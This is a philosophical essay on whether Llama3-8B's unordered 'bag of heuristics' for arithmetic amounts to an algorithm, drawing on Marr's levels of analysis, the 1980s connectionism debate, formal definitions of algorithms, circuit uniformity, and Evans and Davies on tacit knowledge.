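Even a complete list of a model's rules would leave open whether the model has an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues titled their paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and they describe the combination of heuristics as unordered. They do not set out a formal argument from the lack of order to the lack of an algorithm, but a reader could easily supply one:

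1. An algorithm is an ordered procedure.
2. The rules that the model uses for arithmetic are unordered.
3. Therefore, the model does not use an algorithm for arithmetic.

In their introduction, they suggest more cautiously that the models may not use "a single, cohesive algorithm". This caution is sensible because both premises are doubtful.

### Does an algorithm need an order?

The arithmetic procedures people learn at school have an order. A child who starts 226 − 68 with the tens column does not yet know whether they will need to borrow from it for the units column.

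Marr did not think all algorithms are like this, since he treated the choice between serial and parallel methods as a choice between algorithms. His example was the Fourier transform. He classed the Fast Fourier Transform, a standard computer method, as serial, and methods based on laser optics as parallel. In these, light from every part of a picture passes through a lens at once, so no part has to come first. The light that reaches each point behind the lens adds up to one term of the transform.

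Another of Marr's examples is closer to a bag of heuristics. To see depth, the brain has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Marr and Poggio's early algorithm for this has one unit for every possible match. Each unit supports neighbouring matches at the same depth and suppresses rival matches for the same point, and the units keep adjusting together until the pattern settles. In a footnote, Marr placed this kind of "cooperative" computation at the algorithm level too. Unlike a bag of heuristics, the algorithm has a short description, because all the units follow the same few rules.

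Researchers can also test whether a system works in parallel. Ku and colleagues discuss parallel processing as part of the algorithmic level because a system that processes several items at once tends to confuse items with shared features. Someone who has seen a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. Models that accept images make similar mistakes when they describe scenes with several objects. Parallel processing therefore affects behaviour, as one would expect if it is part of a system's method.

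A bag of heuristics can be written as a procedure in the ordinary sense:

1. Check every rule against the two operands, and note how strongly each rule matches.
2. For each possible answer, add up the support from all the rules, giving more weight to stronger matches.
3. Give the answer with the highest total.

In symbols, the answer to a problem with operands a and b is the number c that maximises

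s₁(a, b) v₁(c) + s₂(a, b) v₂(c) + … + sₙ(a, b) vₙ(c)

Here sᵢ(a, b) is how strongly rule i matches the operands, and vᵢ(c), which can be negative, is how much the rule supports c. A person with the list of rules could follow these steps by hand, and they are the kind of description Marr asked for at the algorithmic level. The three steps have a fixed order, and only the checks within step 1 and the additions within step 2 can happen in any order.

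One could object that this is too easy, because the last stage of any transformer follows much the same steps whatever the task. Marr had a similar worry about some of the programs of his time. *In Defense of the Approach*, the chapter of *Vision* that he wrote as a conversation with an imaginary critic, discusses property lists, a general-purpose way for a program to attach facts to an item. Marr considers them a mechanism and not a representation, because a property list can hold anything, so asking what it can and cannot represent is meaningless. "Add up the votes" is just as general, and becomes an account of subtraction only when someone fills in the rules.

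Marr similarly argues that the individual instructions in machine code for the Fast Fourier Transform are useless for understanding the transform until someone adds comments, and that the comments, rather than the instructions, then describe what the code is doing. A label such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" serves as a comment on a neuron. Most of the content of an algorithmic description of the bag is in these labels, so the quality of the description depends on the quality of the labels.

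Nikankin and colleagues may require an algorithm to be general rather than ordered. They write of "robust reusable algorithms" that scale to new problems. Column subtraction works for numbers of any length, while a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 1,580. But generality is separate from order, since a strictly ordered procedure might work for only ten numbers, and an unordered set of rules about remainders might cover many sums that the model never saw in training. Generality is also hard to test here because Llama3-8B has single tokens only for numbers up to 1,000, so any method that produces the whole answer as one token, ordered or not, is limited to that range.

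### Are the rules unordered?

The rules are unordered in one sense, because the neurons in a layer contribute to a sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But this is true of every transformer, whatever it has learned. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds by rotating around circles, which is clearly an algorithm, yet the neurons in its feed-forward layer are as unordered as those in Llama3-8B. A lack of order within a layer therefore does not rule out an algorithm.

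Order in a transformer comes from the sequence of layers. The bag of heuristics also has some of this order, because the indirect heuristics must come before the neurons that use them.

Nikankin and colleagues also call the heuristics "unrelated", which is a more interesting claim because the relations between rules, not their order, determine whether a short description of them exists. For example, a set of ten rules, one for each final digit of the result, has no order, but one sentence describes them all. A rule for results that end in 8, a rule for multiples of 13 and a rule for results between 150 and 180 also have no order, and there is no obvious way to describe them except one at a time.

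The evidence is mixed on whether the heuristics have a common source. The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are related because they share a few cycles, but the rule for multiples of 13 fits none of the known cycles. Nikankin and colleagues labeled each neuron by comparing it separately with a list of possible rules and did not look for a common source, so their labels can't show whether one exists.

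### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

Marr did not require an algorithm to be serial, but he thought that some problems might have no tidy solution. In his 1977 article, he says that a problem has a Type 1 theory when researchers can state what a system computes, and why, separately from how it does so. The Fourier transform has one because its mathematics is the same whether a computer or a lens performs it. He compares such a theory to a result in mathematics, because once somebody has found it, nobody has to find it again.

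A problem has a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting at the same time, and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. Marr's main example was predicting how a protein folds, as many forces twist its long chain into a particular shape. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and different ones matter later. Any simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising studies in 1977 instead simulated the chain, the surrounding fluid and the random effects of heat in detail until the shape was stable.

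Marr adds in a footnote that the two types are ends of a spectrum. Physicists can usually study electrical forces without considering gravity, because the two act independently under normal conditions. In other processes, such as protein folding, several kinds of interaction are about equally important at the same time.

Marr suspected that parts of human vision are closer to Type 2. One is separating an object from its background, which he thought might be several problems mixed together. Solving them takes many kinds of knowledge about how images behave. A researcher has to sort these out one by one, and each addition makes the whole system work a little better. As a model learned more rules, its bag of heuristics would improve in a very similar way.

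Marr also warned that it is hard to know which type of theory a problem has. Failing to find a clean theory does not show that none exists. A large, clumsy program may work well and still contain, among hundreds of minor design decisions, the few that would have led to a clean theory. Something like this happened with multiplication modulo a prime, where trained networks seemed to have no simple pattern until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent.

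The opposite mistake is to trust a clean theory too much. Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in simple statistics, such as the brightness of single points or the relation between the brightness of pairs of points. The theory was concise and fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in their pair statistics and still look the same. Marr instead explained texture perception with a messy collection of processes that group parts of an image together. If Marr was right, Julesz's statistics only approximated what those processes do.

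The helix in GPT-J could be a similar case. It is a good but imperfect summary of how the model represents an operand, and what it misses could be noise or the result of other processes.

Marr also suggests judging a claim that no clean theory exists by the evidence for it and by how well the proposed set of processes works. He gives performance more weight here than he does for a clean theory, because working well may be a Type 2 theory's only merit. The knockout experiments on Llama3-8B do not test how well the rules work on their own, because they removed neurons and left the rest of the model running. To apply Marr's standard, someone would have to write the labelled rules as a separate program, give it the same sums, and check how many it gets right and whether its errors resemble the model's.

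### A clean problem with an untidy method

Marr's Type 1 and Type 2 theories differ in whether there is a clean theory of what is computed. Addition has a complete one, since the conditions a shopper would place on a cash register are enough to define it. A model that adds with a bag of heuristics therefore has a clean computational level and a messy algorithmic one, which doesn't quite fit Type 2. Protein folding, as Marr described it, lacks a clean theory even at the computational level.

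Marr allowed for mixtures of this sort. His theory of how people represent three-dimensional shapes has a clean core, but it depends on intermediate processes, some of which he expected to remain Type 2. *In Defense of the Approach* offers a closer parallel. Marr's imaginary critic suggests that one theory of a task might be far better than another, but only the worse one might be easy for a nervous system to implement. Marr agrees, and thinks this has already happened in research on how people judge shape from shading. Berthold Horn had found equations for recovering shape from shading, which a computer can solve in simple cases. People are not very good at the task, and may rely on simple assumptions that are often false. Marr still considers the equations worth having, because they probably help researchers discover what people do instead.

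Arithmetic helps someone studying Llama3-8B in the same way. A researcher who knows about remainders will recognise evenly spaced stripes on a map of a neuron's activity, even if the model never uses what a mathematician would call a proper method.

Subtraction may also not be exactly what the model computes. Marr says that people doing mental arithmetic are doing something well, "but it is not arithmetic". A language model learns to predict text, so the probability of a text can affect its answers even when it should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report that the older model GPT-4, when asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17% if it was 29. The theory of counting would not predict this gap, which they think probably arises because 30 is more common in ordinary text.

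If Llama3-8B's arithmetic is affected in a similar way, subtraction is only an idealised description of the model at the computational level. This kind of description is more accurate for addition and subtraction than for multiplication, where the model makes more mistakes.

### The dispute over levels in the 1980s

Psychologists had a very similar dispute about an earlier generation of neural networks. Connectionists explain thought and memory with networks of simple units that store knowledge in the strengths of their connections. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a model that spreads every memory over many connections. The psychologist Donald Broadbent conceded that the brain probably stores memories this way, but argued that this is a fact about physical implementation and that psychological theories belong at the computational level.

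Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, which lies between the other two. They placed their model there because it describes how the system represents, stores and retrieves information. At that level it competes with models such as John Morton's, in which each word has its own detector, called a logogen. They agreed that the two kinds of model might compute the same things, but psychologists also want to know how long a task takes, which problems are hard, and what happens when there is noise. For example, two methods of sorting a list give the same result, but one may slow down far more than the other as the list grows.

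The connectionists therefore thought that a network without explicit rules still has an algorithm, but one that traditional models can describe only roughly. They also expected to find several sublevels within the algorithmic level.

Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues raised a different objection. They compared a model like Morton's to a program in Pascal, which people can read fairly easily, and a network to the same program in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions. If the two are equivalent, there seems to be little reason to study the longer assembly version. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two match exactly only if someone wrote the program in Pascal and a compiler translated it. Most possible assembly programs were not produced this way, and there is no guarantee that any Pascal program matches them.

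This reply applies even more clearly to language models, whose methods come from training rather than from a compiler. An exact higher-level description of how Llama3-8B subtracts may exist, but training does not guarantee one.

Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics. Newton's mechanics is an approximation that gives nearly the same predictions as quantum theory for everyday objects and is much easier to use, and physicists know where it fails. Logogens might be approximations of the same kind. In Morton's model, a theorist has to decide whether a word has one logogen or three, but in a distributed network the counterpart of a logogen is a pattern that need not be fully separate from others, so there can be the equivalent of half a logogen. Counting the heuristics in a language model is difficult for a similar reason, because one neuron can have several labels and many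 neurons can share a label.

### Rules as approximations

Smolensky (1988) worked out this view in more detail in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, treating each connection in a network as a soft constraint. Unlike a hard rule, such as "borrow if the upper digit is smaller", a soft constraint has no consequences by itself, because other constraints can override it. Only the whole set leads to a conclusion, and adding constraints can reverse that conclusion. A heuristic in a language model behaves the same way. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not imply that the answer is 158, and a few more neurons in favour of 168 could change the outcome.

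He illustrates the idea with a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. Ohm's law states that voltage equals current times resistance. Each of these three quantities can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, and the law permits 13 of them. If current and resistance both go up, for example, voltage must go up too. The network has many units for permitted combinations, which together constrain its answers as Ohm's law would. No single unit represents the law.

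The network's units change their values hundreds of times before they settle on an answer. Smolensky could group these changes into larger decisions that each fixed part of the answer, in essentially the same order as the steps of a conventional program that applies rules one after another. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always finds the right answer, as though the laws were written inside it. If the information is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, and may violate Ohm's law to do so.

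The example shows that an orderly sequence of steps can appear in a system whose parts have no order. It also shows that a tidy rule can predict all the answers under good conditions without being what produces them. But Smolensky and his colleague built the knowledge of circuits into this network by hand, so the example doesn't show that training tends to create such systems.

Smolensky also described how a network that understands language could follow explicit rules. It would retrieve one instruction from memory, carry it out and then retrieve the next. A language model that writes out its working might do column subtraction this way, even if it uses heuristics when it answers in one step. Someone who says that a model has no algorithm for subtraction should therefore specify which way of answering they mean.

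By 2010, some connectionists had become more critical of tidy descriptions. *Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) compares thought to an anthill. Ants create an elaborate network of passages without a plan, by moving grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up. McClelland and colleagues think that concepts, grammatical rules and even syllables are similar by-products. They note, for example, that the word "memory" has more than two syllables but fewer than three. They consider descriptions in such terms sometimes helpful but often misleading.

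In one of their cases, infants of 8 to 10 months who have repeatedly found a toy in one place still reach there after watching someone hide it in another. The traditional explanation of this mistake is that infants of this age don't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. The researchers favour a model in which infants plan a reach by combining what they see with a memory of earlier reaches. The model correctly predicted that the mistake would sometimes occur with no toy hidden at all, and that it would disappear if the infant's posture changed. The traditional explanation describes the usual mistake well but gives no reason to expect either result. Describing a bag of heuristics as a clumsy form of column subtraction could likewise fit the usual errors but give no reason to expect others.

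### What the middle level is for

Other cognitive scientists thought connectionists had gone too far in this direction. French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure*, accept that structure can emerge from simple units, but complain that connectionist explanations often amount to saying that changes in the weights produced the outcome. They argue that understanding how a system thinks requires observing the many intermediate levels at which patterns from individual units are combined and organised.

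They also argue that an explicit rule can have effects of its own. While teaching his son to read, one of them noticed that a vowel is usually long when a consonant and a final "e" follow it. He had pronounced such words correctly all his life without knowing the rule. Once he knew it, he began to hesitate slightly over exceptions such as "give" and "gone". A system whose behavior merely fits a rule can therefore differ detectably from one that also stores the rule separately.

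Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) object that Marr was not writing about emergence. His levels are levels of analysis, not levels of organisation, so the algorithmic level is not a layer of machinery above the neurons. To say that a model has no algorithmic level must therefore mean that the only answer to how it subtracts is a physical description, not that the model lacks some part. A list of rules, together with the instruction to add up their votes, already answers that question without being a physical description.

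The middle level is nonetheless easy to neglect. *30 Years After Marr's Vision* describes how some neuroscientists try to explain behaviour directly from the physical implementation, while some theorists who use probability theory try to explain it from the problem alone. People who study language models can likewise skip the middle level by appealing only to the weights or the training objective. Neither by itself explains why the model answers 158 and not 168.

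In practice, the boundary between the algorithmic and implementational levels is hard to draw in a neural network. Ku and colleagues say that networks blur it, and that some explanations of how AI systems work may include parts from both levels. For example, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 can be described implementationally, as unit 12,439 in layer 24 of Llama3-8B with particular weights, or algorithmically, as a rule with a condition and a set of answers that it supports. The two descriptions are separate in principle, because training could have given the same rule to a different neuron or divided it among ten, but they become hard to separate when the rule fits the neuron poorly. A neuron can receive an automatic label despite many mismatches, and giving its weights may be the simplest way to say exactly what it does on those prompts.

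Ku and colleagues also mention proposals to divide the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. This division would suit language models. Adding up contributions from many neurons is part of the architecture, which is the same for every task, while the rules for subtraction are part of the algorithm.

### From order to length

A sceptic can drop the claim about order and argue instead that the description may be too long to count as an algorithm. An explanation of how a model subtracts has to leave out most of the physical detail, or it would be no more useful than a list of the weights. But perhaps very little can be left out. Each label covers only part of what a neuron does, so an accurate description needs corrections for thousands of neurons. With those corrections, a description good enough to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, might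 be no simpler than the part of the network it describes. This argument applies Marr's idea of an interaction that is its own simplest description to a method instead of a problem.

This version of the argument is compatible with everything Marr said about parallel algorithms, and Rumelhart and McClelland's point about compilers gives it some support. Marr thought that nobody could understand the Fast Fourier Transform by studying the transistors of the computer that runs it. People can study the formulas instead, which were written before the machine was built, but a trained network might have nothing comparable.

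The conclusion depends on how much error we will accept. Newton's mechanics is very useful even though it is not exact. Similarly, a few circles and some rules about size might predict most of a model's answers, even if the rest required thousands of special cases. The conclusion also depends on how we measure simplicity and on whether the rules are related in a way that lets one statement replace many of them.

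One short description that correctly predicts the model's answers and the effects of interventions would refute the sceptic. But failed searches for such a description support the sceptic only to the extent that they were likely to find one if it existed.

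## Telling a rule from a list

A lookup table also comes with instructions. To add 226 and 68, you find row 226, move across to column 68 and copy the number there. Anyone could follow these steps and always get the right answer, but they would learn almost nothing about addition. Calling a vote among hundreds of rules an algorithm therefore explains very little unless the vote has something that the table lacks.

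Four cases are useful for testing possible criteria: a full table of sums, ordinary column addition, a parallel adder (a chip circuit that computes all the carries at once), and the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B. A sensible criterion should separate the table from column addition and probably group the adder with column addition. We can then apply it to the bag of heuristics.

### What formal definitions allow

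Computer scientists have tried to define algorithms precisely but do not agree on a definition. In *What is an algorithm?*, Gurevich (2016) notes that two articles in the same book approach the question in different ways and give different answers.

Gurevich treats an algorithm as an abstract state machine, in which each step changes a state, such as the digits written on a page so far. According to *What is an algorithm* (Communications of the ACM, 2012), the key requirement is that a step can make only a bounded, local change. Column addition meets this requirement because each step writes one digit and one carry, however long the numbers are. Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, starts instead from recursive definitions, in which a procedure can refer to itself. The factorial of 5, for example, is 5 times the factorial of 4, which is 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on. Moschovakis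 calls an algorithm of this kind a recursor. It relies on basic operations, or primitives, that it does not break down further, such as multiplication in the factorial example.

Neither definition excludes the table. Copying one entry is a small, local change, so the table gives a very short abstract state machine. It also gives a trivial recursor if looking up an entry is one of the primitives. In later lecture slides, also called *What is an algorithm?*, Moschovakis describes algorithms as recursors "from given primitives", and the choice of primitives matters a great deal. For example, adding 226 and 68 takes one step if whole-number addition is a primitive, but several if only one-digit sums are.

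The definitions are not much more helpful about parallel methods. A parallel adder changes more of its state at once as the numbers get longer, so it does not meet Gurevich's requirement. Llama3-8B meets it, but only because its number of neurons never changes. The requirement belongs to a theory of sequential algorithms, and Börger and Schewe call that theory a partial answer in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*. It leaves out mergesort, for instance, which sorts a list by splitting it in two, sorting each half and merging the results. According to *Communications of the ACM*, each formalism can model the other, which leaves open the question of which one is primary.

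The table therefore probably is an algorithm in a formal sense. The useful question is what makes some algorithms better explanations than others.

### Length of description

An obvious difference is size. A table of every addition with an answer up to 999 needs 500,500 entries, because one pair of numbers adds up to 0, two pairs add up to 1, and so on up to the 1,000 pairs that add up to 999. Column addition needs only 200 cases, because there are ten possible digits in the upper number, ten in the lower one, and either a carry or no carry. The same 200 cases also work for longer numbers, while a table for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries.

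In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person uses the book to find each total. The book could be a table with an entry for every list, but it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. It could also be a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of one-digit sums and a few short procedures for using it. Levesque grants that both books contain "algorithms of a sort". But he argues that a person who memorised the table would only be looking up sums, while a person who memorised the pamphlet would really be adding, even without having heard of addition.

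*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) similarly argues that a table of replies could in principle imitate a person in conversation, but the resources it requires would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This argument depends on the rate of growth, so it works best for tasks that can get longer without limit. Human conversations may have a limit, because people have a finite capacity for them. Addition problems can get longer without limit, but the sums that Llama3-8B answers with a single token stop at about 1,000.

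To Levesque, the size of the table matters less than whether the person takes the problem apart, looks up the answers to simpler problems and combines them, in a way that easily extends to longer lists and longer numbers. He also describes a person who totals the list of twenty by repeatedly using a device that stores the sum of any two ten-digit numbers. The device holds 10²⁰ answers, but Levesque says that this person is adding, in a number system with 10¹⁰ digits instead of ten. Column addition needs only eight digit-and-carry cases in binary but two million in base 1,000, which is more than the table of sums up to 999 contains. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person who looked up the answer in the device would not be adding.

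Llama3-8B reads 226 and 68 as single tokens, so adding them is in effect a one-digit sum in base 1,000. Most adults know by heart that 6 + 8 is 14 and use no algorithm for it. Llama3-8B could in principle have memorised its sums in the same way, but the experimental evidence suggests that it breaks the numbers down by rough size, remainder and final digit and then combines the results. In that respect, the bag of heuristics is more like Levesque's pamphlet than his table. It fails his other condition, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not extend to longer numbers.

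Counting neurons is a poor way to place the bag between a rule and a list, because a neuron takes many more bits to describe than a table entry does. The circuit for each operator has 3,200 important neurons in its later layers, which is between 200 cases and 500,500 entries. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An entry in the table is a number below 1,000, which takes about 10 bits, so the whole table takes about 5 million. A neuron in Llama3-8B has three vectors of 4,096 numbers each, two for measuring the strength of the match and one for the output, so the 3,200 neurons contain about 39 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 630 million bits, over 100 times the length of the table.

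Counting labels gives a much smaller figure. A label such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" takes about 22 bits to specify the quantity and its two limits. At that rate, 3,200 labels would take about 70,000 bits, less than 2% of the length of the table. However, the labels leave out how strongly each neuron responds, which answers it promotes, and the prompts on which it departs from its label. They also leave out the neurons that match no known rule. The length of a good description is somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 9,000, and depends on how accurate the description has to be.

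A description may be short and accurate without describing the model's method. There are 90,601 additions with operands from 0 to 300, and Llama3-8B, at 97% accuracy, gets about 2,700 of them wrong. Identifying each of these sums takes about 17 bits, and recording the wrong answer takes another 10. The description "add the two numbers, with the following exceptions" would therefore take about 73,000 bits, roughly as many as the labels. It would correctly predict every answer the model gives, including the mistakes, but would not explain how the model adds.

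This happens because addition has a short description, however the model computes it. Bun (2023), in *Karp-Lipton, Circuit Lower Bounds, Restricted Circuit Classes*, proves that most functions are not like this by counting and showing that there are far fewer small circuits than functions. With 20 binary digits as input and one as output, almost every function needs a circuit of more than 10,000 gates. A circuit that adds two ten-digit binary numbers also has 20 digits of input, but needs fewer than 100 gates. Even a machine that looked up every sum in a table would compute a function with this short description.

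Length is also a poor reason to deny that something is a procedure. A country's tax rules may fill thousands of pages, but an accountant who follows them is still following a method. A long description is harder to understand, and how much harder depends partly on whether the items on the list are related.

### A recipe for the list

Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, have a way to distinguish a list with an underlying rule from one without. They apply it to circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

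A circuit accepts inputs of only one length. *Circuits, Non-Uniform Computation* (Bun, 2023) explains that theorists therefore use an infinite family of circuits, one for each length. The circuits in a family need not resemble one another, so a family can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose we number all the programs and represent program n by a row of n ones. The circuit for inputs of length n can then ignore its input and always output 1 if program n stops, or always output 0 if it doesn't. Each circuit is trivial, but a person would need to know already which programs stop to build the whole family.

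To exclude such cases, theorists require the family to be uniform, which means that one fixed program can print the circuit for any input length. Bun gives a theorem that families whose printing program uses only a small amount of working memory can decide exactly the questions that an ordinary algorithm can decide in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

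The parallel adder shows why uniformity is relevant to bags of heuristics. In binary, 7 + 1 is 0111 + 0001. In column addition, the carry from the rightmost column runs through all the others, as it does in 999 + 1, so no column can be finished before the one to its right. The procedure with negative digits in Dijkstra's note avoids this delay. So does a carry-lookahead adder, which keeps the ordinary digits and finds all the carries together.

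It first checks whether each column generates or propagates a carry. A column generates a carry if both digits are 1, because it then produces a carry regardless of the columns to its right. A column propagates a carry if exactly one digit is 1, because it then passes on an incoming carry but does not start one.

| Column | 4 (leftmost) | 3 | 2 | 1 (rightmost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
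| Second number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Generates a carry? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Propagates a carry? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carry arriving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of the sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let gᵢ mean that column i generates a carry, pᵢ that it propagates one, and cᵢ that a carry arrives there. The adder finds the carries with these formulas:

c₂ = g₁

c₃ = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁)

c₄ = g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND g₁)

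None of the formulas uses another carry, so the circuit can evaluate them all at once. In this example, column 1 generates a carry and columns 2 and 3 propagate it, so the last term for c₄ is 1. Each digit of the sum then depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry into that column. The answer is 1000, or 8. If the gates can take any number of inputs, an adder for longer numbers needs more gates but no more stages. Bun notes that this is true of addition but not of multiplication. The limit on multiplication doesn't apply directly to language models, because neurons can weigh and add their inputs, which makes them more powerful than AND and OR gates.

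Suppose a researcher found this circuit without its formulas and mapped it one gate at a time. One gate would be active when column 1 has two ones and columns 2 and 3 have exactly one each. Another would be active when column 2 has two ones and column 3 has exactly one. A four-column adder has ten such patterns, counting those for a carry out of the last column, a ten-column adder has 55, and a 64-column adder has 2,080. The researcher could easily report a large collection of local checks and no algorithm, even though one rule generates the whole list for an adder of any size: for every column i and every column j at or to the left of i, check whether i generates a carry and every column after i, up to and including j, propagates it.

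One reader of the 2024 interim report on Othello-GPT suggested applying this idea to the model's heuristics. If a short description generates the list, the list may be a crisp algorithm that happens to run in parallel. The patterns that make a move legal have such a description. For every square, each of the eight directions, and every number of discs from one upwards, it includes the pattern in which that many of the opponent's discs come next in that direction, followed by one of the player's own, provided that the line fits on the board. This gives exactly the 1,036 patterns that the report counted on an ordinary board, and would give 360 on a six-by-six board.

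However, the recipe describes patterns, and each neuron in Othello-GPT can cover several of them. The recipe does not specify which patterns a neuron will combine or how strongly it will respond to them. A full account of the network would have to add this information, perhaps neuron by neuron.

The evidence from arithmetic is also mixed. A single formula can generate ten neurons for the ten possible final digits by placing each one at a different point on a circle. If many of a model's heuristics follow such formulas, we can replace the list of heuristics with a much shorter one. A neuron for multiples of 13 is harder to fit into a formula like this. We could use a broader recipe, such as "for every number m, include a rule for each remainder on division by m", but this would generate a huge number of rules that the model does not have. We would then have to list the ones to keep, and that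 list could be as long as the original list of heuristics.

Researchers can guard against such recipes by writing them from some of the neurons and testing them on the others. Suppose they had found neurons for nine of the ten final digits. A recipe based on a circle would predict a neuron for the missing digit, along with its shape and its effect on the logits, while a recipe that only summarised the known neurons would not.

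The most basic difficulty with using uniformity as a criterion for trained networks is that it is a property of families of circuits, while a network is one circuit of a fixed size. Every circuit belongs to many families, some uniform and some not. For example, a table of sums up to 999 could be the first member of a family that uses column addition for longer numbers. Researchers can partly get around this by training a series of networks on versions of a task. McCracken and colleagues did this for modular addition and found one general design across different moduli, which is some evidence of a common recipe, though only for small networks.

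Another difficulty is that training itself could count as the recipe. A short program could generate sums of any chosen length, train a network on them and print the weights. If such a program counted, every network trained this way would belong to a uniform family, however disorganized its internal computation. The strict definition probably rules this out, because training must keep all the weights in memory, but looser definitions allow any program that prints the network in polynomial time. For our purposes, the recipe must describe what the parts of the circuit do, which a training program does not.

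The lookup table also has a recipe, which is to write a + b in row a and column b for every a and b. Bun's theorem excludes the table because a program with so little memory cannot run long enough to print a table that grows exponentially. But growth is irrelevant within the fixed range of Llama3-8B's single-token sums, where the table has a shorter recipe than any bag of heuristics. Uniformity can show that a rule generates a list, but that rule may exist only in the mind of the person who wrote the list.

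### What breaks together

Philosophers of language have faced a similar problem. A theory of meaning for a language is a set of basic statements, or axioms, from which one can work out what every sentence means. Several sets of axioms may give the same meanings, and speakers can't usually say which set, if any, they use. In 1981, Gareth Evans proposed a way to choose between these sets, and Martin Davies then developed it.

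*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and the predicate "F" means bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of the language lists the 100 meanings. Another has an axiom for each name, an axiom for each predicate and one principle for combining them, which makes 21. A third has only 20 because it builds the combining principle into the axioms for the predicates.

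Two speakers could agree on every sentence even if one had memorised the list and the other combined words. Evans suggested telling them apart by how they gain and lose the ability to understand sentences. If the speaker who combines words forgets that "a" names John, all ten sentences about John should become unintelligible together. The speaker who memorised the list could forget "Fa" and still understand "Ga". When a new name is introduced, a speaker who combines words and already knows the predicates can hear one sentence, realise who the name refers to, and immediately understand the other nine, while a speaker who memorises sentences has to learn all ten separately.

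Davies added evidence about how speakers revise meanings to separate the theories with 20 and 21 axioms. Suppose that speakers start combining a predicate with a name to deny the description, so that "Fa" means that John is not bald. A speaker with a separate combining principle could change all 100 sentences by changing that one principle. If each predicate had its own version of the principle, the speaker would have to change all ten. The general requirement is that a theory's structure should match the causal structure of the ability it describes. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) calls this the mirror constraint and defends it.

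*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's ideas to language models. Davies looked for what he called a causal common factor, a mechanism that takes part in every transition of a certain kind. Changing a common factor should affect all the answers of that kind, whereas in a network that has memorised its answers one by one, changing the mechanism for one answer doesn't affect the others. Budding's main example is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights to change a stored fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model then gave the new location in response to differently worded prompts, which suggests that its answers to these prompts all depend on a shared mechanism. Budding considers this evidence preliminary.

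We can run the same test on the four ways of doing arithmetic by removing one part and seeing which problems fail:

| Method | Part removed | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | The entry for 226 + 68 | Only 226 + 68 |
| Column addition | The case 6 + 8 with no carry | Every sum that uses this case in any column |
| Four-column parallel adder | The check (p₃ AND p₂ AND g₁) | 16 of the 256 possible sums |
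| Bag of heuristics | A rule for results from 150 to 180 | Some or all of the 4,216 subtractions that satisfy the rule |

If both operands are below 500, the missing case in column addition affects 2,500 of the 250,000 sums through the units column alone. In the adder, the missing check makes 0111 + 0001 come out as 0000, because the carry no longer reaches column 4.

The bag of heuristics clearly differs from the full table, because each heuristic applies to many problems. The knockout experiments showed that removing a heuristic usually hurts accuracy more on the problems it covers than on others. The effect is less clean than in the language with ten names, where a speaker who forgets "a" loses ten sentences completely. A model that loses one heuristic usually still gets the answer right, because other heuristics support the same answer. The groups of problems that the heuristics cover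 also overlap irregularly. A subtraction may depend on ten heuristics or fifty, whereas every sentence in the example depends on exactly one name and one predicate.

Researchers could also remove every neuron that supports results ending in 8, retrain the model on a few problems with such results, and test it on the rest. If the model relearned a shared rule, accuracy should recover on the rest too, whereas with a table only the retrained problems should recover. However, the wider recovery might also occur because the model learned a new method during retraining. To avoid altering the model, researchers could instead use the saved copies of Pythia-6.9B to check whether all the problems under one heuristic improve at about the same time during the original training.

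Davies doubted that neural networks could pass his test. He thought that inputs of the same kind must share an identical property for the network to send them all to the same mechanism. Networks with distributed representations seemed to lack such a property, because a word like "coffee" produces different activity in different contexts. Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to have similar vectors. Llama3-8B's addition hardly needs this weaker condition, because the token 226 has the same initial vector in every problem. The first operand also comes before the rest of the problem, so later tokens can't change how the model represents it at that position.

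### Shared causes without a shared rule

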